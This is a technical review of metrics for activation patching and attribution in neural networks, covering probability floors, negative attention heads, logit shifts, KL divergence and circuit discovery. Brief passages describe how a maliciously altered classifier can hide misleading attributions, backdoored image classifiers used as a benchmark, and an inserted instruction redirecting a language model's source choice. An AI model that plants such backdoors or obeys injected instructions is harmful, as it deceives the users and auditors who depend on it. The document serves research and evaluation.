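Exact activation patching avoids the vanishing gradients of confident predictions, but the metric's range still limits the effects it can measure. Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, patching a run that starts at probability p can lower the metric by at most p or raise it by at most 1 − p, however strongly the component acts.

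When the right answer's probability p is small, it can rise much further than it can fall. If p is 0.03, a component that adds 2 to the answer's log-odds raises p to 0.186, a gain of 0.156, while one that subtracts 2 lowers it to 0.004, a loss of only 0.026. Denoising usually starts from a low p because the corrupted prompt is meant to make the right answer unlikely.

### A negative head that probability missed

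Zhang and Nanda documented the problem in 2023 using 500 indirect-object prompts on GPT-2 small. They corrupted each prompt by replacing the second mention of the subject with the other name, then restored the clean output of one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average across all heads.

Logit difference, probability and KL divergence all detected the same five helpful heads and the negative name mover head 10.7. Only probability missed the other negative name mover, 11.10.

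In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no restored head could score below −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the detection limit at −0.027. To be detected, a negative head therefore had to cut the probability by more than 90%. Head 11.10 cut it by almost three quarters, from 0.03 to 0.008, but went undetected because its score was only −0.022.

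The detection rule also made negative heads harder to detect. Helpful heads can raise the probability by up to 0.97, and their large scores increase the standard deviation that a negative head's score has to exceed. A rule that compared each head's effect with that head's own variation across prompts might have detected head 11.10 from the same data.

The floor compresses negative effects but doesn't erase them. On a prompt that matched the averages, restoring 11.10 would lower the log-probability by 1.32, about as much as a rise in probability from 0.03 to 0.11 would increase it. A researcher who has saved the probabilities for each prompt can therefore recover the effect by taking logarithms.

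Other corruptions give the negative heads more or less room:

| Corruption | Probability of the right name | Largest possible fall | Negative heads detected with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the subject replaced by the other name | 0.03 | 0.03 | 10.7 |
| Random noise added to the second mention | 0.13 | 0.13 | 10.7 and 11.10 |
| All three name positions filled with unrelated names | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | None |

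Logit difference detected both heads in all three cases. However, adding noise is not a good remedy for the floor. With noise, probability and KL divergence also flagged head 0.10 as harmful, although it helps on normal prompts. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, and they recommend replacing tokens instead.

A floor on the metric can't explain every missed negative head. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the first two names, probability and KL divergence both missed heads 10.7 and 11.10, while logit difference again detected them. KL divergence from the clean output has no upper limit as the correct name's probability approaches zero, so a bound did not cause it to miss the heads.

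The choice of corruption can matter more than the choice of metric. Every metric missed two of the three name mover heads when the corruption changed the second mention of the subject, but logit difference and KL divergence found all three when it changed the first two names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that each combination of method and metric finds a different, incomplete set of heads on this task.

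Two apparent remedies have limits of their own:

- **Patching in the other direction.** Noising starts from the clean run, where the right name had a probability of 0.48, so effects of either sign have room. Zhang and Nanda did not test this direction. In a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, corrupting a negative head could raise it by at most 0.01, so the ceiling would hide the head instead.
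- **Dividing by the corrupted probability.** The largest possible fall is then −1, but the largest possible rise from 0.0005 is about 2,000. Zhang and Nanda tried an existing metric that contains such a ratio on arithmetic problems in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It produced an extremely sharp peak, which they traced to the tiny denominators.

### Missed helpful heads and sharper peaks

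Probability also missed helpful heads on two other tasks. On Python documentation, logit difference detected seven combinations of head and position, and probability only two. On the Greater-Than task, logit difference detected five heads and probability three. Probability missed head 6.9, which had appeared in earlier, more detailed studies of the circuit. Only KL divergence detected 10.7 as a negative head on this task, so logit difference missed a component too.

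The shape of the curve from log-odds to probability is a likelier reason for missing moderately helpful heads. The floor can't be the cause, because restoring a helpful head raises the probability. Below a probability of 0.5 the curve is convex, so each extra unit of log-odds adds more probability than the one before. Starting from 0.01, adding 1 to the log-odds raises the probability by 0.017, and adding 4 raises it by 0.345, about 21 times as much. A few strong heads can then score so high that the detection limit rises above the scores of moderate ones.

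The same curve may explain Zhang and Nanda's result on factual recall. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time, at each token position. Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that the model retrieves such facts mainly at the last subject token. To compare positions, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided that by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens.

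| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced by a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has a clear lead when the metric is probability. With logit difference, that lead is small under token replacement and disappears under noise, where the middle tokens have the larger total effect. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency in GPT-J. The evidence that recall is concentrated at the last subject token therefore depends heavily on the metric.

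An example shows how convexity could produce this gap. Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 0.01. Patching at the last subject token adds 4 to the log-odds in one layer and nothing elsewhere, while patching at the middle tokens adds 1 in each of four layers. Summed over layers, the two effects are equal in log-odds, but in probability they are 0.345 and 0.067, a ratio of about 5.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and gives "overly sharp" plots, but neither they nor Zhang and Nanda check whether this explains the ratio of 4.33. One test would be to recompute the ratio with the log-odds of the right answer, which depends on every token, as probability does, but lacks the final convex step. If the ratio fell to about 1.2, convexity would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 4, the gap would more likely come from the tokens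 that logit difference leaves out.

Convexity should also make the effect of patching several components together larger than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda found this for adjacent MLP layers. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak joint effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum, depending on the number of layers. But the joint effect typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% across their combinations of metric and corruption, which included logit difference, so the network's own nonlinearity probably contributes.

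*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger surplus in a newer model, Qwen-3 4B. The model picks the best of four web sources, and an inserted instruction changes its choice. Restoring the clean output of one attention head raised the probability of the original choice by 13.85 percentage points, and restoring another raised it by 10.27. Restoring both raised it by 47.63 points, almost twice the sum. Either convexity or an interaction between the heads would have this effect, and probabilities alone can't distinguish the two.

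### The floor in newer models

The largest model Zhang and Nanda tested had 6 billion parameters, and none of the 2026 studies discussed in this section repeats their search for negative heads. However, the conditions for a floor do occur in newer models.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) whether various actions were acceptable. The probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the benchmark examples. Shi therefore measured effects by the log of the ratio between the probabilities of accepting and rejecting words, reasoning that changes in probability would be negligible.

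This holds for decreases from a very low probability, but not for some increases. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.05 to 0.28. Shi's experiments added a steering vector to the residual stream instead of patching, but the floor applies to both interventions because it comes from the output.

Researchers still use probability to study suppression. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models use words the prompt tells them to avoid. It patches a layer's activations from an ordinary run into a run with the prohibition, and treats a fall in the word's probability as evidence that the layer normally suppresses it. If the prohibition has already made the word very unlikely, its probability has little room to fall, so the test can miss suppression.

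Taking the difference between two probabilities doesn't remove the bounds. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores interventions on Qwen3-8B and other models by the probability of "True" minus that of "False", after restricting softmax to those two tokens. This metric is a squashed logit difference:

p(True) − p(False) = tanh(½ × logit difference).

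If the right answer is "True" but the corrupted prompt gives a logit difference of −6, the metric starts at −0.995. A helpful component can raise it by almost 2, but a harmful one can lower it by at most 0.005.

### Accuracy and rank

Accuracy is flat except at ties, so only exact patching can use it, and the score on each prompt is all or nothing. Suppose the logit difference on a corrupted prompt is −3.5, and restoring three heads separately would raise it by 3, 3 and 4. Only the third head changes the answer, so it scores 1 and the other two score 0.

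Rank, the position of the right answer among all tokens, has the same defect, although it has more thresholds. It changes only when the right answer and another token swap order. Heimersheim and Nanda plotted rank for their Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 medium. It jumped at about layer 15, when the right answer moved into first place, but showed none of the other changes.

Averaging a threshold metric over prompts makes it change more gradually, but the result depends on how many prompts were near the threshold. If a patch lowers the logit difference by 2 on every prompt, accuracy in choosing between the two names falls by the share of prompts whose logit difference was between 0 and 2. The same patch can therefore look important on a hard set of prompts and irrelevant on an easy one.

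In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) measured the gap between the two kinds of metric in GPT-2 small. They patched between indirect-object prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, trying to make the model choose the wrong name. Most of their patches replaced only an activation's component along one direction. They recorded the average percentage fall in logit difference, where 100% means the two names have equal logits, and *interchange accuracy*, the share of patched runs in which the model gave the wrong name.

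| What they patched, at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP, found by optimization | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Direction in the residual stream, found by optimization | 140.7% | 74.8% |

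Makelov and colleagues prefer logit difference because several components often carry the same signal. A component that removes 46.7% of the logit difference rarely changes the answer alone, but three together would. If the logit difference starts at 3.5, each component removes about 1.6, so two leave the right name ahead by 0.2 and three put it behind by 1.4. This assumes that the effects add up, which is not always true in this circuit because it has backup heads.

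The 46.7% figure is also the paper's main example of a misleading result. Patching the whole MLP doesn't lower the logit difference at all. The optimized direction combines two parts: one that differs between the prompts but can't affect the output, and one that can affect the output but barely differs between the prompts. Patching along this direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, which activates a normally dormant pathway.

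The patch's effect on the logit difference is therefore real, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction. A researcher who relied on the 4.2% interchange accuracy would have correctly dismissed the direction, but for the wrong reason.

The fourth row shows that an average can mislead too. The average fall exceeds 100%, yet the model gave the wrong name in fewer than half of the runs. Large reversals on some prompts can outweigh smaller effects on many others.

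### The case for bounded metrics

Users see a model's answers, and the model's probabilities determine how often it gives each one. A component that lowers the logit difference from 8 to 6 has almost no effect on how often the model gives each answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore accept accuracy for confirming that a complete circuit still produces the right answer, but recommend continuous metrics for finding the circuit's components.

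Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024) used both logits and probabilities to study how Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answer multiple-choice questions. They found logits useful for detecting components that demote an answer. If option A has a logit of 10, B and C have 2 and D has −2, D is clearly demoted relative to B and C. After softmax over these four options, B and C each have a probability of about 0.0003 and D about 0.000006, so all three look like zero on a plot.

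Probabilities have other advantages. They measure an answer against the whole vocabulary, which determines what the model writes, and they are unaffected by changes that shift every token's logit equally, such as the rise in all logits at layer 31 of Olmo. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that logit scales differ between models, which makes logits hard to compare across them.

The results of Sun and colleagues show how much this can matter. They restored the clean attention pattern of one head at a time on the source-selection task:

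| Model and head | Rise in the original choice's logit | Rise in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, head 18.19 | 0.767 | 21.3 points |
| Qwen-3 4B, head 24.29 | 4.391 | 13.4 points |

The Qwen head has almost six times the other head's effect on the logit but a smaller effect on the probability. Probability better shows which intervention did more to restore the original choice, but it isn't a neutral measure of the heads' strength because it also depends on how far the inserted instruction had pushed each model from that choice.

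*Beyond Patching* reports the difference between two probabilities alongside the logit difference, because the probability difference has a fixed range of −1 to 1, which makes prompts easier to compare. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) also uses two metrics. One records whether patching gives the correct option the highest logit of the four, and the other compares the change in that option's logit with the average change across the options. The second metric can detect partial effects that don't change the ranking.

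Bounded scores also make statistical guarantees easier. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a confidence interval for the average of any score between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. Estimating the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 independent samples. The inequality gives no sample size for a raw logit difference, because that metric has no fixed range.

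Asiaee bounds the patching score by clipping the usual normalized change in logit difference to the range 0 to 1. A negative head that lowers the unclipped value by 0.3 on every prompt therefore scores 0, the same as a head that does nothing. A head that raises it by 0.3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the rest scores 0.15, although its average effect is zero. Clipping at −1 instead of 0 would preserve these negative effects, but doubling the range quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee, to about 2,950.

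## Is a raw logit a sound quantity to attribute?

A raw logit is unbounded and does not saturate when the model is confident, but part of it has no effect on the predictions. If a component raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, yet a method that explains a single logit still gives that component a nonzero score.

### Changing a logit without changing the predictions

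Let h(x) be any function of the input x, and add it to every logit. The probability of token t becomes

exp(z(t) + h) / Σᵤ exp(z(u) + h) = eʰ exp z(t) / (eʰ Σᵤ exp z(u)) = p(t).

The factor eʰ cancels, so every probability stays the same on every input, but the gradient of the logit changes from ∇z(t) to ∇z(t) + ∇h. Setting h(x) = v · x − z(r) gives the right answer's logit any chosen gradient v. The new logit is v · x, which can be unrelated to how the model works.

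A simpler choice is h(x) = −z(r), which fixes the right answer's logit at zero. Statisticians often do this in models with several outcomes, using one outcome as the reference. In the three-token example, the logits are 5, 1 and 0 with component A and 2, 1 and 0 without it. After the subtraction, they are 0, −4 and −5 with A and 0, −1 and −2 without it. The subtraction leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces A's effect on the logit of "Mary" from 3 to 0. Exact patching also gives 3 and 0, so a better estimator would not remove the discrepancy. A's effect on the logit difference is 3 in both networks.

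The two networks compute different logits, so attributing raw logits does not strictly break implementation invariance. But the networks make the same predictions, and a researcher who wants to explain those predictions would get a different explanation from each. Lerma and Lucas conclude that integrated gradients has to use probabilities to preserve implementation invariance.

### An altered image classifier

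Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a pair of networks from VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photos. VGG19's last pooling layer outputs a grid with many channels at each position. They summed the activations of all channels at the top-left position, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit.

They then compared Grad-CAM heat maps for the two models. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions, sums the channels weighted by these averages, and keeps only the positive part. When computed from probabilities, the maps were the same for both models and highlighted the relevant object, such as a soccer ball or a dog. When computed from logits, the altered model's maps highlighted the top-left corner regardless of the class being explained.

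Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, so the alteration should increase every channel's weight equally and brighten each position in proportion to its total activation. The published maps brighten only the corner, so they may come from a version that keeps the gradients at each position separate. With either version, the alteration changes the logit maps but cannot change the probability maps.

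Further training would not remove the added connection, because the loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so its gradient with respect to the common shift is zero. Weight decay could weaken the connection, since it shrinks weights regardless of the loss. Lerma and Lucas point out that an attacker could publish an altered copy of a model that users would struggle to detect, because its outputs are the same as the original's.

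### Why do logit gradients usually look sensible?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) made the same observation about common shifts in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They asked why the logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers still tend to highlight relevant pixels when those gradients could be anything.

Their hypothesis treats a classifier as an implicit model of images. Any logit can be split into two parts:

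z(c) = log p(c) + log Σᵤ exp z(u).

The first part is the log-probability of class c. If we read exp z(c) as an unnormalized probability of seeing this image together with class c, the second part measures how likely the image is overall. Classification training constrains only the first part. On this reading, the gradient of z(c) points towards images that are more typical of class c under the model. The gradient may therefore look sensible because the implicit image model is roughly right, not because the gradient explains the classification.

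To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which improves the fit of the implicit image model, and another used a reversed form that worsens it. A third penalized large logit gradients. The researchers generated images from each network by starting from a random input and following a logit's gradient upwards, then checked how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

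| Training | Accuracy of the network | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

They also replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured the remaining accuracy. Score matching and the gradient penalty gave the best results, and reversed score matching gave the worst. Gradients from the two best networks identified the pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did.

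Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explaining models with logit gradients. Their experiments support the link between gradient quality and the implicit image model, but do not isolate the effect of the shift common to all class logits. The extra training also changed the classifiers, and a smoother network may have cleaner gradients for any metric. A more direct test would compare a fixed network's logit gradients before and after subtracting the part common to all classes.

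They also show that gradients of the loss can mislead. For example, adding a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), with ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 10. Exact patching largely avoids this problem because it compares loss values, so the wave would change its result by at most 0.002. Exact patching doesn't protect against a common shift, though, because the shift changes the logit itself.

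### The case for probabilities and its exception

Lerma and Lucas, who compare scores before and after softmax, give two further reasons to prefer probabilities. First, the training loss is −log p(r), so its gradient is −∇p(r)/p(r). The gradient of p(r) alone therefore captures a cause's whole effect on the loss, whereas a calculation from logits needs the gradients of all the logits. Second, training compares the probabilities with the targets, so the logits are only an intermediate step. Even loss functions that accept logits apply softmax internally.

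They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which they suggest may do better with logits. They recommend probabilities for integrated gradients and RSI Grad-CAM, which collect gradients along a path.

The earlier arguments for using logits, that they do not saturate and that components add to them almost linearly, also apply to the difference between two logits. This difference has the further advantage that it does not change when both logits shift by the same amount.

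### Which metrics cancel the common shift?

If we add the same amount s to every logit, then by the chain rule the metric's derivative with respect to s is the sum of the entries of g, the metric's gradient with respect to the logits. Such a shift therefore always leaves the metric unchanged exactly when those entries sum to zero for all logit values.

Of the differentiable metrics compared earlier, only the raw logit fails this test. Its output gradient has a single non-zero entry, 1, so the entries sum to 1, whereas they sum to zero for every other metric.

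Subtracting the average of all the logits works too. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the mean-centered logit is

z(r) − (1/V) Σₜ z(t).

A shift common to all the logits cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues used this idea in the first version of DeepLIFT (*Not Just A Black Box*, 2016). For each input to the last layer, they subtracted its average weight across the classes from each of its weights, so an input that contributed equally to every class would score zero. The 2017 version instead subtracts the average contribution across classes from each contribution score. The two corrections are equivalent for a linear last layer. In a test on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues also subtracted one digit's scores from another's, which cancels the common shift.

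Centering a network's weights gives a less contrived example than the altered VGG19. The centered copy makes the same predictions as the original, and neither network contains anything designed to deceive, but raw-logit attribution can produce different scores for the two.

The table compares three metrics on the components from the worked example. A adds 3 to "Mary", B adds 2 to both names, and C takes 1 from "John".

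| Metric | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean-centered logit | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The mean-centered logit detects all three components here only because the vocabulary is tiny. It averages the logit difference between the correct token and every token in the vocabulary, giving unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones. With 50,000 tokens, C would score only 0.00002. Centering removes the common shift, but in a language model, suppressing a single competitor barely changes the metric. Log-odds avoids this by weighting competitors by their probability.

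Some recent methods for language models still attribute a single, uncentered logit. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) start from the target token's unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's logit. They pass this vector backwards through a linearized copy of the network and score each input token by the dot product of its embedding with the vector that reaches it.

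Their method does not use a corrupted prompt, so it is more exposed to common shifts. Activation patching compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one, so a shift that a component produces equally on both cancels out. A method with only one prompt counts the whole shift.

The method nevertheless performed well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Jantsch and colleagues tested each set of scores by measuring how the right answer's probability changed when they removed the highest-scoring tokens and when they kept only those tokens. On factual recall, the method scored 28.09 on a measure combining both tests, against 19.57 for the best competing method. Because the tests used probabilities, scores dominated by common shifts should have done badly. Jantsch and colleagues did not test a centered version, which would need almost no extra computation. Every step of the backward pass is linear in the vector,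 so subtracting the average unembedding vector at the start would center all the scores.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves an exact relation between Grad-CAM maps for logits and for probabilities. Let E(c) be the logit map for class c before Grad-CAM discards negative values. The probability map is then

p(c) Σₖ p(k) [E(c) − E(k)]

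where the sum runs over the other classes k. This follows from the earlier formula for the gradient of a probability, because a Grad-CAM map is linear in the gradient. A common shift adds the same pattern to E(c) and every E(k), so it disappears from the probability map.

The subtraction helps even without a deliberate alteration. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not because the formula subtracts the map for "boxer".

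Cai also shows the probability map failing on an image of an axolotl, which ResNet-18 identified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not. Cai attributes this to vanishing gradients. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM rescales each map before displaying it, so a map that was only faint would look normal.

Rounding could explain the rest. In single precision, p(c) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed weight of E(c), p(c)(1 − p(c)), is zero and only the competitors' maps remain. Alternatively, the software may add a small constant when rescaling to avoid dividing by zero, and that constant would be much larger than the values in such a faint map. Log-odds computed directly from the logits would avoid the vanishing gradient and still cancel the common shift.

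Cai instead proposes adding the logit and the log-probability. The table gives Grad-CAM results for ResNet-18 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It shows how far the model's confidence falls, in percent, when only the highlighted regions remain (lower is better) and when they are masked (higher is better). The last column gives the size of the highlighted area.

| Quantity explained | Fall with only highlighted regions | Fall with highlighted regions masked | Size of the map |
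|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.20 | 42.20 | 27.58 |
| Probability | 32.55 | 38.89 | 28.87 |
| Logit + log-probability | 18.71 | 51.90 | 38.68 |

Logits did slightly better than probabilities, even though both tests measure changes in probability. The sum did much better, but its maps were also larger, which helps on both tests by leaving more of the picture visible in the first and hiding more of it in the second. A common shift in the logits also distorts the sum's maps, as it does the raw logit's, because the entries of the sum's gradient with respect to the logits add up to 1. Replacing the raw logit with a mean-centered one would fix this.

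These tests have no known right answer to compare the maps with. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) creates one by training image classifiers with a backdoor, so that they predict a class chosen in advance whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, the trigger. A good attribution method should give its highest scores to the trigger's pixels. Yang and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels with those from the same picture without the trigger and checked whether the model still predicted the chosen class. They also measured how much of the trigger each method found.

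They tested nine methods on three datasets and found that the better choice depended on the type of method:

- Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities.
- Integrated gradients and three similar methods did better with logits.
- Three methods based on plain input gradients gave mixed results on the first test, but located the trigger better with logits.

The first two results contradict what Lerma and Lucas recommend. Cai's theorem may explain the Grad-CAM result. The benchmark ranks pixels within a single image, so a small gradient does no harm unless it is lost to rounding. Subtracting the other classes' maps, however, can remove irrelevant regions.

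The result for integrated gradients is harder to explain. It also conflicts with earlier work. Miglani and colleagues found that the flat part of a logit's path adds noise, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* found that logits did worse in every test. Perhaps a backdoored model switches to the chosen class abruptly. Most of the change in probability would then fall within a short stretch of the path, which a limited number of steps could sample badly.

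Yang and colleagues found that the gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. They attribute this to softmax, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as image size. They also tried a contrastive output, which compares the target class with the others. It performed about as well as the better of the two standard choices for the integration methods, but less well for the methods based on plain gradients.

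### Do trained networks contain large common shifts?

Neither Srinivas and Fleuret nor Lerma and Lucas measured common shifts in an ordinary trained network. Lerma and Lucas say the problem could conceivably arise unintentionally, and suggest that separate training runs could produce models with the same predictions but different logit gradients. They give no example of either.

The way image classifiers are trained gives some reason to expect the shift common to all logits to be small. Suppose the last layer multiplies a feature vector f by a matrix with one row of weights per class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class t's row is (p(t) − y(t))f, where y(t) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero across the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average row. If training starts from 1,000 independent random rows, their average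 is about 1/√1000, or 3%, as long as a typical row. The common shift is the dot product of this average row with f, so it should usually be small compared with the individual logits.

The argument is weaker for language models. Developers usually train them with Adam, an algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately, so the updates to the rows no longer cancel exactly. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed its input tokens, which gives the rows a second source of gradient. As a result, the average row can drift from its starting value.

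There is some evidence that logits shift together in ordinary networks. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw all the logits rise at layer 31 of Olmo 7B. In the ordinary CIFAR-100 network that Srinivas and Fleuret trained, adding random noise to a picture tended to raise its class's logit. Noise is unlikely to make a classifier more confident in the right answer, so other logits probably rose too. But raw logits located backdoor triggers well in the benchmark, so any common shifts in those models were too small to hide them.

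Researchers could settle the question for a particular model by running one extra backward pass from the average of all the logits. This would estimate how much each component contributes to the shift shared by all the logits. Subtracting those scores from the raw-logit scores would give the scores for the mean-centered logit.

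## Should the metric compare two answers or the whole output?

The difference between two logits is unaffected by any shift common to all logits, but it depends on only two tokens out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. KL divergence from the clean output depends on every token, so it can detect changes in the output that leave the difference between those two logits the same.

### Blind directions

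Let d(t) be the change that a patch makes to the logit of token t. The logit difference between answers r and w changes by d(r) − d(w), whatever happens to the other tokens. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the possible changes form a V-dimensional space, and the logit difference depends on only one direction in it. A patch can move the logits in the other V − 1 independent directions, called blind directions, without changing the metric. KL divergence has only one blind direction, adding the same amount to every logit, because it is zero only when every probability stays the same.

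Suppose component N adds 3 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" in the three-token example, where the clean logits are 5, 1 and 0. Without N, the logits are 2, −2 and 0. The logit difference is 4 either way, so N scores zero. But removing N lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.976 to 0.867 and raises that of the third token from 0.007 to 0.117, giving a KL divergence of 0.098.

Whether N should count depends on the question. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit difference for the indirect-object task partly because it leaves out the circuit that determines whether the next word is a name. But N helps explain why the model writes "Mary" rather than "the".

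The corrupted prompt also matters. If it only swaps the two names, N behaves the same way in both runs, so exact patching gives it a score of zero under either metric. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, instead uses corrupted prompts with three new names (such as Alice, Bob and Charlie), none of them repeated. If N promotes whatever names appear in the prompt, its corrupted activation promotes the new names. Patching that activation into the clean run then raises the KL divergence but leaves the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged.

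Comparing the right answer with several wrong ones doesn't reduce the number of blind directions. If the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the average of the other two logits, N scores 1.5. But a component that adds 1 to "John" and subtracts 1 from the third token scores zero, although the original logit difference would have detected it. Any weighted sum of logits depends on a single direction, so covering every direction would take V − 1 separate logit differences.

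### Keeping the sign of an effect

The main argument for logit difference is that components add to it almost directly through the residual stream. Logit difference also shows whether a component helped or harmed the right answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, uses it in most of its experiments. If an intervention pushes the metric below its value on the corrupted run, the toolkit reports a negative faithfulness score instead of rounding it up to zero.

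KL divergence loses this information in noising experiments, where any change from the clean output raises it. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda define the effect as the divergence of the corrupted run minus that of the patched run, so the sign shows only whether the patch moved the output closer to the clean one (positive) or further away (negative). A helpful component that overshoots the clean output can still score badly.

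### Damage that looks like recovery

Logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. On a corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that indiscriminately damages the model and pushes its output towards a uniform distribution will then raise the logit difference.

An extreme hypothetical case shows how large this false positive can be. On the clean prompt, "Mary" has a probability of 0.49 and "John" 0.014, matching the averages for GPT-2 small. The corrupted prompt swaps these two probabilities, and a patch disrupts the corrupted run so badly that all 50,257 tokens become equally likely.

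| Metric | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run after the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.56 | −3.56 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.71 | −4.27 | −10.82 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0 | 1.69 | More than 4.6 |

The normalized logit difference gives this patch a score of 0.5, as if it had restored half of the behavior. The other two metrics show that the output got worse.

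Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers, which would reveal the problem. A different corrupted prompt can also prevent the problem. If the second "John" becomes "Sally", the two names are about equally likely in the corrupted run, so the logit difference starts near zero and flattening the output keeps it near zero.

### Why automated circuit discovery turned to KL

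KL divergence needs no chosen answers. It also appealed to Conmy and colleagues because it penalizes a circuit for doing the task better than the model as well as for doing it worse. With logit difference as the objective, ACDC removes any edge whose removal raises the score, including edges from the negative heads, so the resulting circuit can outperform the model it should explain. On the indirect-object task, the full model had a logit difference of 4.11, but some small subgraphs exceeded 15.

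They tried two ways to fix the logit difference. One was to minimize the absolute gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. This was unstable, because whether ACDC kept an edge depended on the circuit's logit difference at that point in the search. Suppose an edge contributes 0.5. When the circuit is at 5.0, removing the edge brings it closer to the model's 4.11, so ACDC discards it. When the circuit is at 3.5, removing the same edge widens the gap, so ACDC may keep it. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

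The other fix was to remove an edge only if removing it barely changed the logit difference in either direction. On the indirect-object task, this did even worse than maximizing the logit difference. Penalizing changes in both directions therefore does not seem enough to explain KL's advantage. KL's sensitivity to the rest of the output may matter more.

Conmy and colleagues compared the metrics on circuits that other researchers had found by hand. For each task, they ran the search once with KL and once with the original study's metric. The table gives the areas under the curves for recovering the known edges, on the same scale as the earlier HISP results. Subnetwork Probing learns by gradient descent which components to keep.

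| Task and its own metric | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | Subnetwork Probing, KL | Subnetwork Probing, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (logit difference) | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Python documentation (logit difference) | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| Greater-Than (probability difference) | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 |

Only the first two rows compare KL with logit difference, and KL does clearly better only in the first. The paper's text describes ACDC as better with the task metric on Python documentation, which contradicts these figures. The indirect-object result comes from 50 prompts with a single template. On the Greater-Than task, the choice of metric made a large difference to ACDC but almost none to Subnetwork Probing.

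Still, the comparison may understate the case for KL. Researchers had used the task metrics to find the known circuits. This should favor those metrics, yet KL recovered the circuits about as well or better.

How the researchers replaced activations mattered as much as the metric. When they set activations outside the circuit to zero instead of using corrupted ones, ACDC's score with KL on the indirect-object task fell from 0.869 to 0.539, a larger drop than switching to logit difference caused.

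### Irrelevant changes

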